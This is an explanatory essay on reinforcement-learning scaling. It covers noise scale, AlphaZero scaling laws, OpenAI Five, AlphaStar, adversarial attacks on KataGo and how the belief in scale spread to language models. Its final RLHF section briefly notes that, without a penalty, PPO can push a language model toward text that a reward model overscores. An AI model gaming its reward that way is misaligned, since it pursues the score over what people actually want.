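McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, estimate the largest useful batch with a quantity called the gradient noise scale:

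B = tr(Σ) / |G|²

G is the true gradient, averaged over all possible data, and |G|² is its squared length. The numerator, tr(Σ), measures how much the gradient varies between examples, summed over the network's parameters. With a batch of B examples, the noise in the gradient estimate is as large as the true gradient.

An update from a batch of size b achieves about 1 / (1 + B/b) of the improvement that a noiseless gradient would give, where B is the gradient noise scale. If B is 1,000, a batch of 100 achieves 9% and a batch of 200 achieves 17%, so doubling the batch nearly doubles progress. Doubling the batch from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the figure only from 91% to 95%.

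The earlier example with two equally likely actions shows how luck in the rewards creates noise. With the value function subtracted, trying left and trying right produce the same update, so the noise scale is 0. Suppose that luck raises or lowers every reward by 10 points. The average update stays the same, but the noise scale rises to 400, and the agent needs hundreds of tries to tell which action is better.

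In a long game, everything else that affects the result acts like this luck. McCandlish and colleagues therefore expected high values for tasks with rare rewards or long horizons. They measured at least 10 million for five-player Dota, more than for the one-on-one game, and suspected that the five-player game's greater variety of situations explained the difference. For ImageNet, a standard image-recognition task, the value ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 during the main phase of training.

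The noise scale predicts the useful batch size only to within about a factor of ten, and testing the prediction for five-player Dota was too expensive. With a noise scale of 10 million, the formula implies that the eightfold larger batch in OpenAI Five's later tests should have made training about seven times as fast. The actual speedup was 2.5 times, though the noise scale was probably lower at the modest skill those tests reached.

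### Training compute against search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero agents of different sizes to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. To measure skill directly, he saved 2,800 versions of the agents and played every pair trained on the same board size against each other 1,024 times. Training took about 500 GPU hours.

Between random and perfect play, the best agents gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Results on small boards predicted results on larger ones well.

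Jones also varied how many positions the agents searched before each move. With ten times the training compute, an agent could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. An agent that searches 64 positions per move could therefore search about four if it trained ten times as long. If it instead searched 512 positions, the most Jones tried, it would need about a sixth of its original training to play equally well.

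Whether longer training or more search uses less compute overall depends on how much the agent will play. Suppose its original training took as much compute as 100 million evaluations of the network. Training ten times as long adds the equivalent of 900 million evaluations and saves 60 per move, so it reduces total compute only after 15 million moves. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, since search has to find a good move in only one position while training has to improve play in all of them.

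### AlphaZero in other games

Extra compute brought smaller gains in Connect Four and Pentago (five in a row on a board with rotating quarters) than in Hex. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found that playing strength in both games grew with compute to the power of 0.55. Elo is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, so tenfold compute adds 220 points. The gains were predictable within each game, but the rate for Hex does not carry over to other games, or at least not to other network designs.

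The best network size grew with compute to the power of about 0.62, so ten times as much compute calls for a network about four times as large. If this rule also held for Go, AlphaGo Zero's network would have been up to 100 times too small for the compute used to train it. The rule may not apply, since Neumann and Gros note that Go is a much larger game and that AlphaGo Zero used a different kind of network. A smaller network also leaves time for more search during a match.

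Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that strength at two other games, checkers and Oware (a game of moving seeds between pits), rose with network size and then fell. Many games of checkers or Oware lead to the same few endings, so late positions appear unusually often in the training data. The larger networks predicted these late positions better but became worse at the early positions that matter more for winning.

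### Scaling without an opponent

In many tasks, the only measure of skill is a score, which can rise unevenly as an agent improves. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent must learn to aim and dodge to score 5 or 10 but needs little more skill to reach 15 or 20. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) replaces the score with "intrinsic performance", the minimum compute needed to reach that score across all network sizes. If that minimum is 2 units for a score of 15, every agent that scores 15 has an intrinsic performance of 2, however much compute its own training used.

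Using PPO and a close relative, they found that intrinsic performance, I, followed

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps of experience, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each task. If the network is too small, the first term stays large however long the agent trains. If experience is scarce, the second term limits what a larger network can achieve. The formula fitted three simple video games, one-on-one Dota and a digit-recognition task, once they excluded the start of training.

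In the digit task, researchers could artificially lengthen the horizon by crediting each reward to more of the earlier actions. The experience needed rose roughly linearly with the horizon, because crediting irrelevant actions adds noise to the gradient. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times more training on Dota than on the digit task with the shortest horizon.

Intrinsic performance is measured in compute, so it cannot predict what score an agent will reach with more compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving every agent an Elo rating. Each of 1,024 test levels counts as a match, which the agent with the higher score wins. The study used A2C, the simple actor-critic method from 2016, on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game of exploration, crafting and fighting.

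| Study | Task | Elo gain from tenfold compute | Expected score against the smaller budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jones | Hex | 500 | 95% |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 78% |
| Zheng and colleagues | StarPilot | 241 | 80% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Craftax | 224 | 78% |

Zheng and colleagues then trained agents with 10¹⁹ operations, 100 times more than the largest runs behind their forecast. Both agents fell short of the predicted rating, but by no more than about 80 points. The Craftax agent scored 54.0%, compared with the previous published best of 20.6%, after 135 billion frames of experience instead of 4 billion. This is good evidence that a plain, ten-year-old algorithm can benefit from scale, but 10¹⁹ operations is 0.12 petaflop/s-days, and OpenAI Five used over 6,000 times more.

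Despite the steady trend, at one compute budget in Craftax a smaller network beat a larger one that had been ahead at a lower budget. At that stage, agents were giving up fighting to learn how to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward. Zheng and colleagues suggest that replacing one skill with another needs no extra network capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more data for the same compute.

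### Why larger networks often failed

The failures were more serious in value-based methods such as DQN, which learn the value Q(s, a) of each action from stored experience. *Stop Regressing* (2024) notes that simply adding parameters could make these methods perform worse, whereas it usually improves language models.

One cause is that the network's training targets depend on its own estimates. It learns to predict r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.9 and an update raises the next estimate from 0.6 to 0.9. The target for the current step then rises from 0.54 to 0.81, although nothing in the game has changed. Programs usually compute the target with an older copy of the network, which delays these shifts but doesn't prevent them. The data also changes as the agent improves. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at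 Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) blame these changes combined with network designs that propagate gradients poorly.

Training on changing targets can also cause loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning new things. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links this partly to growth in the network's parameters, which makes each update smaller relative to them. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large networks developed more inactive units and their gradients collapsed late in training. Resetting these networks restored learning, which suggests that this deterioration had been limiting them. Large networks with many of their connections removed kept learning and gained nothing from resets.

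Loss of plasticity is only part of the explanation. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to simulated control tasks and found that unstable value targets did more damage than plasticity loss in the hardest settings.

### Repairs that made larger networks useful

Some fixes changed what the network predicts. *Stop Regressing* trained the network to classify values into ranges instead of predicting a single number. With this change, IMPALA agents trained on variants of the Atari game Asteroids improved more reliably as their networks grew.

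Other failures came from poor settings. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) varied how many updates an agent makes per step of experience. More updates reduce the experience needed but use more compute, and too many can harm learning. Once they lowered the batch size and learning rate as the number of updates rose, they could predict from small runs how much data and compute larger runs would need. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) varied network size, which the earlier study had kept fixed, and found that each size has a largest useful batch, beyond which the network overfits. This limit was higher for larger networks. The noise scale predicts only that batches above the limit waste compute, not that they cause overfitting.

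The largest gains came from a different learning objective. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach goals with contrastive RL, a method from 2022. Its critic learns to classify whether a goal state came from the same attempt as a given state and action, so its training targets do not depend on its own value estimates. Increasing network depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance 2 to 5 times on object-handling tasks and more than 50 times on some tasks with a simulated human body. The simulated human threw itself at the goal with 4 layers but walked upright with 16. On one maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers.

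These networks needed residual connections and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals between layers at a similar scale. With standard value-based methods, going beyond four layers brought no gain or made results worse. Deep networks also needed good data to outperform shallow ones. When a shallow agent collected all the experience, a deep network learned from it no better than a shallow one. Depth also rarely helped in tests on fixed datasets.

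### When existing algorithms scaled unchanged

PPO can also stop improving, but sometimes more data per update fixes this. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trained agents to move simulated robots of 512 shapes. Some agents stalled because their policies changed too much in response to noisy batches. Learning resumed at once when the researchers limited these changes more tightly, so the networks had not lost the ability to learn.

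Running more copies of the environment reduces the noise and also makes the policy change less for each step of experience. In Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks, the usual setup stalled before 10 billion steps. With over a million copies, 512 times the usual number, performance kept improving up to a trillion steps. Beukman and colleagues adjusted the batch size and learning rate but kept PPO's update. They tested only tasks with frequent rewards, so more copies may not help an agent that rarely finds a reward.

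Existing algorithms scaled best when extra compute went to fresh experience or more search and the agent already received useful feedback. They needed changes more often when the compute went to larger networks that learned from stored data and their own value estimates. The projects of 2016 to 2019 mostly used their compute for experience and search, which probably helped them avoid the worst problems with larger networks. AlphaGo Zero also had residual blocks from the start.

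Small experiments could easily have hidden this difference. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, found that the algorithms that do best with little data do not always do best with a lot, and that researchers had drawn wrong conclusions by relying on small-data rankings.

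## Sample inefficiency, restricted rules and exploitable play

Four months before OpenAI Five began beating amateur teams, Irpan (2018), a robotics researcher at Google Brain, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a long critique of the methods behind it. He wrote that whenever people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he thought this was right at least 70% of the time. He complained that agents needed absurd amounts of experience, that their successes came on simplified problems, and that they performed badly against opponents they had not trained with. Critics raised all three objections against the large systems too.

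Irpan also described how unreliable training was. When he trained an agent to balance a simulated pendulum, three of ten runs failed, although the runs differed only in their random seed. Large projects seem to have had less trouble with this. OpenAI's four identical Dota 2 runs finished within about 2 TrueSkill points of one another, perhaps because their huge batches averaged out much of the noise.

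### Thousands of years of practice

Irpan's main example of wasted experience was Rainbow, the best Atari agent of 2017. It needed 18 million frames of each game, or 83 hours of play, to reach the median human score, while most people pick up an Atari game within minutes. The larger systems used far more:

| Agent | Experience in training | Human comparison | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rainbow, one Atari game | 83 hours | Five minutes | 1,000 |
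| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 4.9 million games | Lee Sedol's estimated 50,000 games | 100 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 29 million games | The same 50,000 games | 580 |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | Up to 200 years | Ten hours a day for ten years | 50 |
| Robot hand, Rubik's Cube | 13,000 years | An 80-year lifetime | 160 |
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years | Nonstop play since Dota 2 came out in 2013 | 7,500 |

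The human figures for the last three rows are deliberate overestimates, so the true ratios are higher. Vinyals and Silver explained in an online Q&A that AlphaStar's 200 years amount to about 10 million ten-minute games. No other agent in the league had more.

After the win over OG, OpenAI acknowledged that the power of current algorithms depended on massive experience, which could be impractical to gather outside a simulation. It called reducing the amount of experience needed a next challenge, but also pointed to the robot hand's success after training in simulation. That is a good reply only for tasks with a fast enough simulator.

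The ratios also somewhat overstate people's advantage in learning, because a person who starts a new game already knows about objects, enemies and maps, while most of these agents began with random parameters. Prior knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because people also adapt faster once both sides know the game. Irpan (2019) quotes an interview in which N0tail, one of the OG players who had just lost, said his team would surely win at least one of five more games and would win "very very reliably" after 50. Nobody tested this forecast, but 50 games take less than 38 hours, and OpenAI Five's training system produced that much play every 1.5 seconds.

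### Agents that learn from two hours of play

Results on Atari show how much of the sample inefficiency came from the algorithms of the time. DQN had not reached the median human score after 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours of play per game. A 2017 successor reached it in 70 million frames, and Rainbow needed only about a quarter as many. Two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new methods had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised, including sample inefficiency.

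The clearest progress in sample efficiency came later. In 2021 EfficientZero, an agent based on MuZero, passed the median human score on 26 Atari games, rather than the usual 57, with about two hours of play per game. Unlike MuZero, it trains its learned model to make each predicted state resemble the one that actually follows, so it can learn from every step of play, even when there is no reward. BBF (2023) reached roughly human-level scores with the same two hours of play and without looking ahead. It used a larger network, trained it many times on each piece of experience, and periodically reset part of it so that it could keep learning.

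DreamerV3 (2023) trains mostly inside its own learned model of the environment. It learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long chain of steps, without human examples. EfficientZero V2 (2024) did better than DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks with limited data, including simulated robot control.

New algorithms that do more computation per step of experience cut the experience needed from 83 hours to two, a factor of about 40. This does not contradict the claim that existing algorithms scale, and the reduction is hard to extend to the big projects. Reusing data slowed OpenAI Five's learning, and none of the sample-efficient agents has mastered a game as large as Dota 2.

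### What OpenAI left out of Dota 2

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a reduced version of the game. OpenAI limited the heroes to 17 of 117 and removed three items and a power-up that let a player control several units at once. Berner and colleagues say they removed these to avoid the added technical complexity.

The hero limit is the most serious restriction because OpenAI tried to relax it and ran out of time. Going from 5 heroes to 18 had barely slowed training, so the team expected adding more to be as easy. It then trained with up to 25 heroes for several weeks. The agent reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG. OpenAI suggested that the network might be too small, that the new heroes might need more time to catch up with the old ones, or that the larger pool might need better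 matchmaking. A bigger network or a longer run would only require more compute, whereas new matchmaking would be a change of method. OpenAI retired the agent from competition without having investigated which explanation was right.

A small pool of heroes also made it possible to choose heroes by checking all 4.9 million pairs of teams. With 117 heroes, there are about 22 quadrillion pairs. Irpan noted that the full game would therefore need a learned method of choosing heroes, which he thought was feasible but another hurdle. He was also disappointed that strategies learned with so few heroes might teach human players little about the full game.

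Direct access to game data matters less for the claim about algorithms, because IMPALA and DQN had already learned from screen images. However, nobody has shown that PPO could learn Dota from the screen with a practical amount of compute. The agent also received all the visible information at once at every step, while a person has to click on units to inspect them. Berner and colleagues doubt that this biased the comparison with human players much.

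The data the agents received may have made teamwork easier, however. Irpan (2018) had expected the five agents to need a way to communicate, but then realised that each one could see its teammates' positions, health and recently used abilities, and could infer from these what they had just done. OpenAI Five is therefore weaker evidence about cooperation between agents that can't observe each other so closely.

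The agent's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see. Berner and colleagues could not find reliable figures for professionals. A slight advantage in speed can decide a fight, so it matters when judging how far the agent outplayed OG, but it has little to do with whether PPO can learn from rewards that arrive many minutes later.

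### AlphaStar's camera and clicks

The dispute over fairness was sharper in StarCraft II, where players have to control many units at once. In the matches of December 2018, AlphaStar saw all the visible units on the map without moving a camera. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that the agent reacted after 350 milliseconds and averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, its two professional opponents. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

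Average action rates are a poor guide to speed because they can hide short bursts. An agent that makes 200 actions a minute for nine minutes and 1,000 in the tenth averages only 280, but that one minute may contain the decisive battle. DeepMind soon clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's, and that TLO's high figure came partly from keys that repeat an action rapidly. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, AI Impacts judges the claim that superhuman speed and accuracy won the matches to be mostly correct. It adds that a fair comparison has to account for mouse accuracy, the camera and the difference between combat and routine actions.

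DeepMind's evidence on how much the camera restriction mattered is mixed. It trained a new agent that had to move the camera, and by its internal ratings this agent was almost as strong as one without that restriction. But MaNa beat a prototype of the new agent that had trained for seven days. In later tests of agents trained only to imitate people, those without the camera restriction beat the Elite bot in 96% of games, compared with 87% for those with it.

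The version that reached Grandmaster level later in 2019 used the camera throughout. According to DV Hardware, it could make at most 22 non-duplicated actions in any five seconds, which ruled out long bursts of rapid actions. Google DeepMind worked out the restrictions with TLO. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the agent's peak action rates were now well below those of human players. They found that loosening the limit on actions made the agent weaker, possibly because it perfected small manoeuvres in training instead of learning varied strategies.

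The December matches are therefore weak evidence that AlphaStar could outthink professionals, but its Grandmaster rating strongly suggests that it could play very well with roughly human controls. Reinforcement learning worked under both sets of rules, so the dispute is mainly about how AlphaStar compared with people.

### OpenAI Five against the public

Beating a champion twice shows little about how an agent handles unusual tactics. The day after the OG match, Irpan predicted that somebody would find a trick to beat OpenAI Five once the public could play it, as visitors had done with the one-on-one bot in 2017. OpenAI opened the agent to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019 in an event called Arena.

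Over those four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some right after choosing heroes and a few probably for technical reasons. Without the abandoned games, the agent won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%.

Only 29 teams beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, and one of them won 10 of the 42 games it lost, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). GamesBeat reports that 115 people won at least once and that 63% of them held the game's top rank, Immortal. The ten wins by one team suggest that it had found a repeatable way to win, much as N0tail expected, but no trick that ordinary players could use became widespread.

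Arena is decent evidence that OpenAI Five was hard for people to exploit in a few days, but weak evidence that it had no serious flaw. The evidence for AlphaStar is limited in a similar way. Its opponents on the official server did not know whom they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their tests did not directly measure how well it would withstand repeated play. A flaw can stay hidden for a long time, as one did in KataGo, the strongest public Go program.

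### How a weak player beats KataGo

Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a practice partner since 2019 without noticing that beginner-level play could beat it. In 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* described a second program, the adversary, trained solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it needs to query that network but not to see its parameters. Training starts against early, weak versions of KataGo and moves on to stronger ones.

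The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo did not search. The researchers then blocked this strategy and trained a new adversary with about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo often rated its chance of winning above 99% until a move or so before the capture.

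| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 positions | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million positions | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million positions | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is far stronger than any person when it searches 4,096 positions a move. When it searched 10 million, which takes over an hour a move on good home hardware, it still lost most of its games to an adversary trained to beat it. Human amateurs easily beat this adversary, which plays Go badly and wins only by exploiting one weakness in KataGo.

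People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same kind of attack on several other leading programs.

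Irpan's essay had described this type of failure on a small scale. In one of his experiments, an agent trained against a perfect opponent in a simple mathematical game did worse against an imperfect one. He thought self-play, where both sides improve together, was the most stable setting and made a partial exception for it, but KataGo learned by self-play and was still vulnerable.

### Three defences and their failure

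People can easily understand and avoid ring captures, so the weakness ought to be easy to fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to fix it.

KataGo's developer had already begun the simplest one in December 2022, by starting a small share of self-play games from hand-written positions that contained such rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues resumed the adversary's training against the improved networks, and it learned to win again with rings of a slightly different shape. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

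For the second defence, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. This resembles AlphaStar's use of exploiters. The final network beat every adversary from earlier rounds, but newly trained ones still defeated it:

| Defended network | New attack | KataGo's search per move | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
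| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 positions | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 positions | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, continued from earlier rounds | 65,536 positions | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 positions | 81% |

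The attack in the last row took less than 5% of the compute used to train the KataGo network it beat, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained the first transformer-based Go program to reach professional strength, but ring attacks beat it too. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness. An agent that only plays copies of itself may learn a faulty way of judging whether a group of stones is safe, because its opponent shares the mistake and never exploits it.

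The best defence of scaling is that more computation does help. Extra search lowered the attackers' win rates, and KataGo's added training meant that new attacks took more compute to find. The team that discovered the ring attack thinks that much more adversarial training might eventually make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of compute. So far, though, attackers have needed only a fraction of the defender's compute. These attacks weaken the claim that existing algorithms scale more than Dota's restricted hero pool does, because the fault may lie in the training method. Programs trained by large-scale self-play beat every human champion in ordinary games but still misjudged a shape that a novice can learn to handle.

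### How Irpan changed his mind

In February 2018 Irpan doubted that hardware would fix everything, and he credited progress in AI about equally to hardware and software. After OpenAI Five that June, he revised the split to 60–40 in favour of hardware. He had expected the long games to require more than PPO, and he wrote that he could no longer ignore the growing number of standard algorithms that "just work if you try them at the right scale".

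By 2020 his estimate was 65% compute, and Irpan (2024) raised it to 80%, by then mostly because of language models. These are rough personal judgements, but over six years he revised them only upward.

His view of where reinforcement learning works changed much less. In the 2018 essay, he wrote that it helped to have almost unlimited experience, a simplified problem, self-play, and a clear reward that is hard to cheat. In 2024 he wrote that self-play had turned computation into data, but only in game-like settings with at most a few hundred objects, a reliable reward of suitable difficulty, and a simulator that was easy to reset and ran faster than real time. Elsewhere, he said, it had used computation without producing anything useful.

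## How the belief in scale passed from games to language models

Irpan watched OpenAI Five from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, the belief that computation had been the bottleneck became a reason to raise billions of dollars, much of which the company later spent on language models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, now says that the company first noticed how much scale helps in its Dota project. Emails and interviews from 2017 partly support him, but they also show researchers at the company drawing similar conclusions from work on images and text.

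### From missing ideas to missing hardware

In February 2016, less than three weeks before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Sutskever told Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". He wrote that computers might also be too slow, but researchers couldn't tell. He thought large clusters were worth having but mattered less than talented people. OpenAI (2024) published this email and several later ones during its legal dispute with Musk. The company chose which emails to release, but they still show what its leaders thought before they knew how things would turn out.

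By 12 June 2017 Sutskever believed that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Until recently, laboratories had only been able to use a large cluster to run more experiments side by side, so universities could compete with Google. Researchers had now learned to combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment, which could be 100 times larger than what one machine could run in the same time. One of his examples was Dota, where every experiment on the one-on-one game already used more than 1,000 processor cores and adding machines still improved the results.

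A month later, Sutskever told Musk in an email that neural networks had been the right idea all along and had only needed modern hardware. His evidence came from image recognition. Google had used about 100 times the usual compute to improve a classifier's design automatically, and Facebook had trained a large network on 256 graphics processors with almost no loss of efficiency.

Sutskever had not yet concluded that existing algorithms scale. In the same email, he wrote that several key ideas were still missing, such as how to build curious systems and how to use knowledge of one subject to learn another. He expected researchers to find the right algorithms in "a competitive multiagent simulation" once they had enough hardware to test them. In his June update, he described self-play as a key path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He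 predicted that within three years chatbots would be convincing and robotics would be completely solved. In mid-2017 he already believed strongly in compute, but he applied that belief more to games and robots than to text.

### How the Dota team described the lesson

After the one-on-one bot's success that August, OpenAI still thought it would have to advance AI further to master the five-player game. Brockman and Szymon Sidor, a research scientist on the project, discussed their approach that November in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017). Sidor complained that researchers kept adding features to their models while few tried to understand existing methods and their limits. Researchers had long believed that each processor should handle as small a batch as possible, but he pointed to Facebook's image-recognition team, which fixed the bugs in ordinary training code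 and found that much larger batches worked.

Sidor said that the fastest way to improve the Dota bot was usually to scale up algorithms the team had already implemented. He estimated that the work most people would call machine learning science took a few person-weeks, far less than the engineering.

When OpenAI announced OpenAI Five in June 2018, it said that reinforcement learning could produce long-term planning "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations upon starting the project", as quoted in NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision*. After the win over OG in April 2019, OpenAI added that most of its research effort had gone into achieving and using the necessary scale, and that it expected Dota to remain useful for its research. The lesson the Dota team drew in public was about reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not mention language models, although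 it had announced GPT-2, its second large language model, two months earlier.

### Brockman's later accounts

In a 2025 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Brockman said that OpenAI had not set out to prove the scaling hypothesis but had observed it in its own work, "for the first time" in Dota. The hypothesis is that suitable methods keep improving as they get more compute. By his account, Jakub Pachocki and Sidor began by training a small agent on 16 cores and doubled the number of cores every week. Performance doubled each time, and he said the gains never ran out.

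He told nearly the same story under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026) quotes him as saying that the team kept expecting the gains to peter out, "but it never did".

The story can't be exact. Starting from 16 cores, weekly doubling would reach about 131,000 in 13 weeks. OpenAI had a working agent by March 2017 and was using 128,000 cores in June 2018, so the average doubling time was at least five weeks. It is also unclear what "twice as good" means for a Dota player. In OpenAI's later batch-size tests, eight times as many machines made learning only about 2.5 times as fast. Brockman described the progress more modestly in 2017, saying that some of the bot's weekly improvements came from longer training, but many came from new ideas, added features and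 removing unnecessary parts.

Brockman also had an interest in this account. Newsday (2026) reports that his share of OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, and his testimony supported the company's argument that it had changed its structure because it needed compute. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but part of the defence was that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not establish where the belief in scale came from.

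### The sentiment neuron

In August 2025 Brockman traced OpenAI's approach to a different experiment, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025). In early 2017 OpenAI had trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The network learned to represent whether a review was positive without labels, and researchers used this representation to build a sentiment classifier that set a record. The result became known as the sentiment neuron.

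This account has better contemporary support than most recollections, because Brockman opened the November 2017 interview with the same experiment. He said that the effect disappeared in a slightly smaller network and that nobody knew what a larger one would do, "because we can't run those models yet". So he was already connecting scale with text prediction in the year the Dota bot first beat professionals.

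The two stories are compatible. On Dota, OpenAI could keep adding compute and watch the results improve, while the sentiment neuron suggested that a network could learn something useful by predicting text. But neither story supports the claim that the belief in scale began in games and only later spread to language.

### From compute estimates to a company that could pay for them

The clearest link from games to language models is money. In a post from March 2024, OpenAI says its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would require billions of dollars a year. But in July 2017 Sutskever wanted only to expand the company's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run it for a year. He thought the hardware for AGI would eventually cost less than $10 billion.

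Dota helped turn these estimates into a plan. According to a court document quoted in PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*, Musk personally asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for additional discounted compute for the project, and Nadella agreed. On the night the bot beat Dendi, Musk wrote to the other founders that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event". Negotiations over a for-profit company took up the next six weeks but broke down over Musk's demand for control.

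Brockman was counting on further demonstrations to attract investors. His notes from 6 November 2017, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), put the company's needs for 2018 at up to $150 million. They also contain a hypothesis about fundraising: "after robot hand and 5v5, totally diff world". Musk had told him that investors would run away when they saw the eventual figure of $10 billion.

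OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, a month before the win over OG, so that win cannot explain the decision, though the one-on-one bot and the first results with five players may have contributed. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and later provided the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that OpenAI spent about $30 million on compute in 2017. Its headline puts expected spending for 2026 at $50 billion, nearly 1,700 times as much.

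### Staff who worked on both

The projects shared people from the beginning. Rafal Józefowicz, who wrote OpenAI's scripted Dota bot, also co-wrote the sentiment neuron paper. Sutskever and Tim Salimans co-wrote both the Dota paper by Berner and colleagues and the paper on GPT-1, the company's first large language model built on the transformer design. Three more members of the Dota team, Christopher Berner, Scott Gray and Christopher Hesse, later co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 (2023) name Pachocki as overall lead of pre-training and Sidor as deputy lead for optimisation.

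People who had spent ten months keeping one enormous Dota training run going later did similar work on language models. This is good evidence that their engineering experience carried over, but weaker evidence that the Dota results changed their beliefs, since several of them had worked on language before Dota.

In his interview with Sequoia Capital, McGrew said that some of the robot hand team's ideas later played a part in large language models, though he did not say which. The project also led Zaremba to favour pre-training.

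### PPO and human feedback

OpenAI brought PPO to language models in September 2019 with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. People compared several continuations of a text and picked the best. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, then used PPO to train the language model to produce text that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI used the same approach in 2022 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

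The reward for a response y to a prompt x is

R = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, ρ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a response scores 2.0 and β is 0.1. If training has made the response 20 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.3 and the reward is 1.7. If training has made it 20,000 times as likely, the penalty is 1.0 and the reward falls to 1.0. Without the penalty, PPO can push the model towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly. AlphaStar used a similar penalty to keep its agents close to human play.

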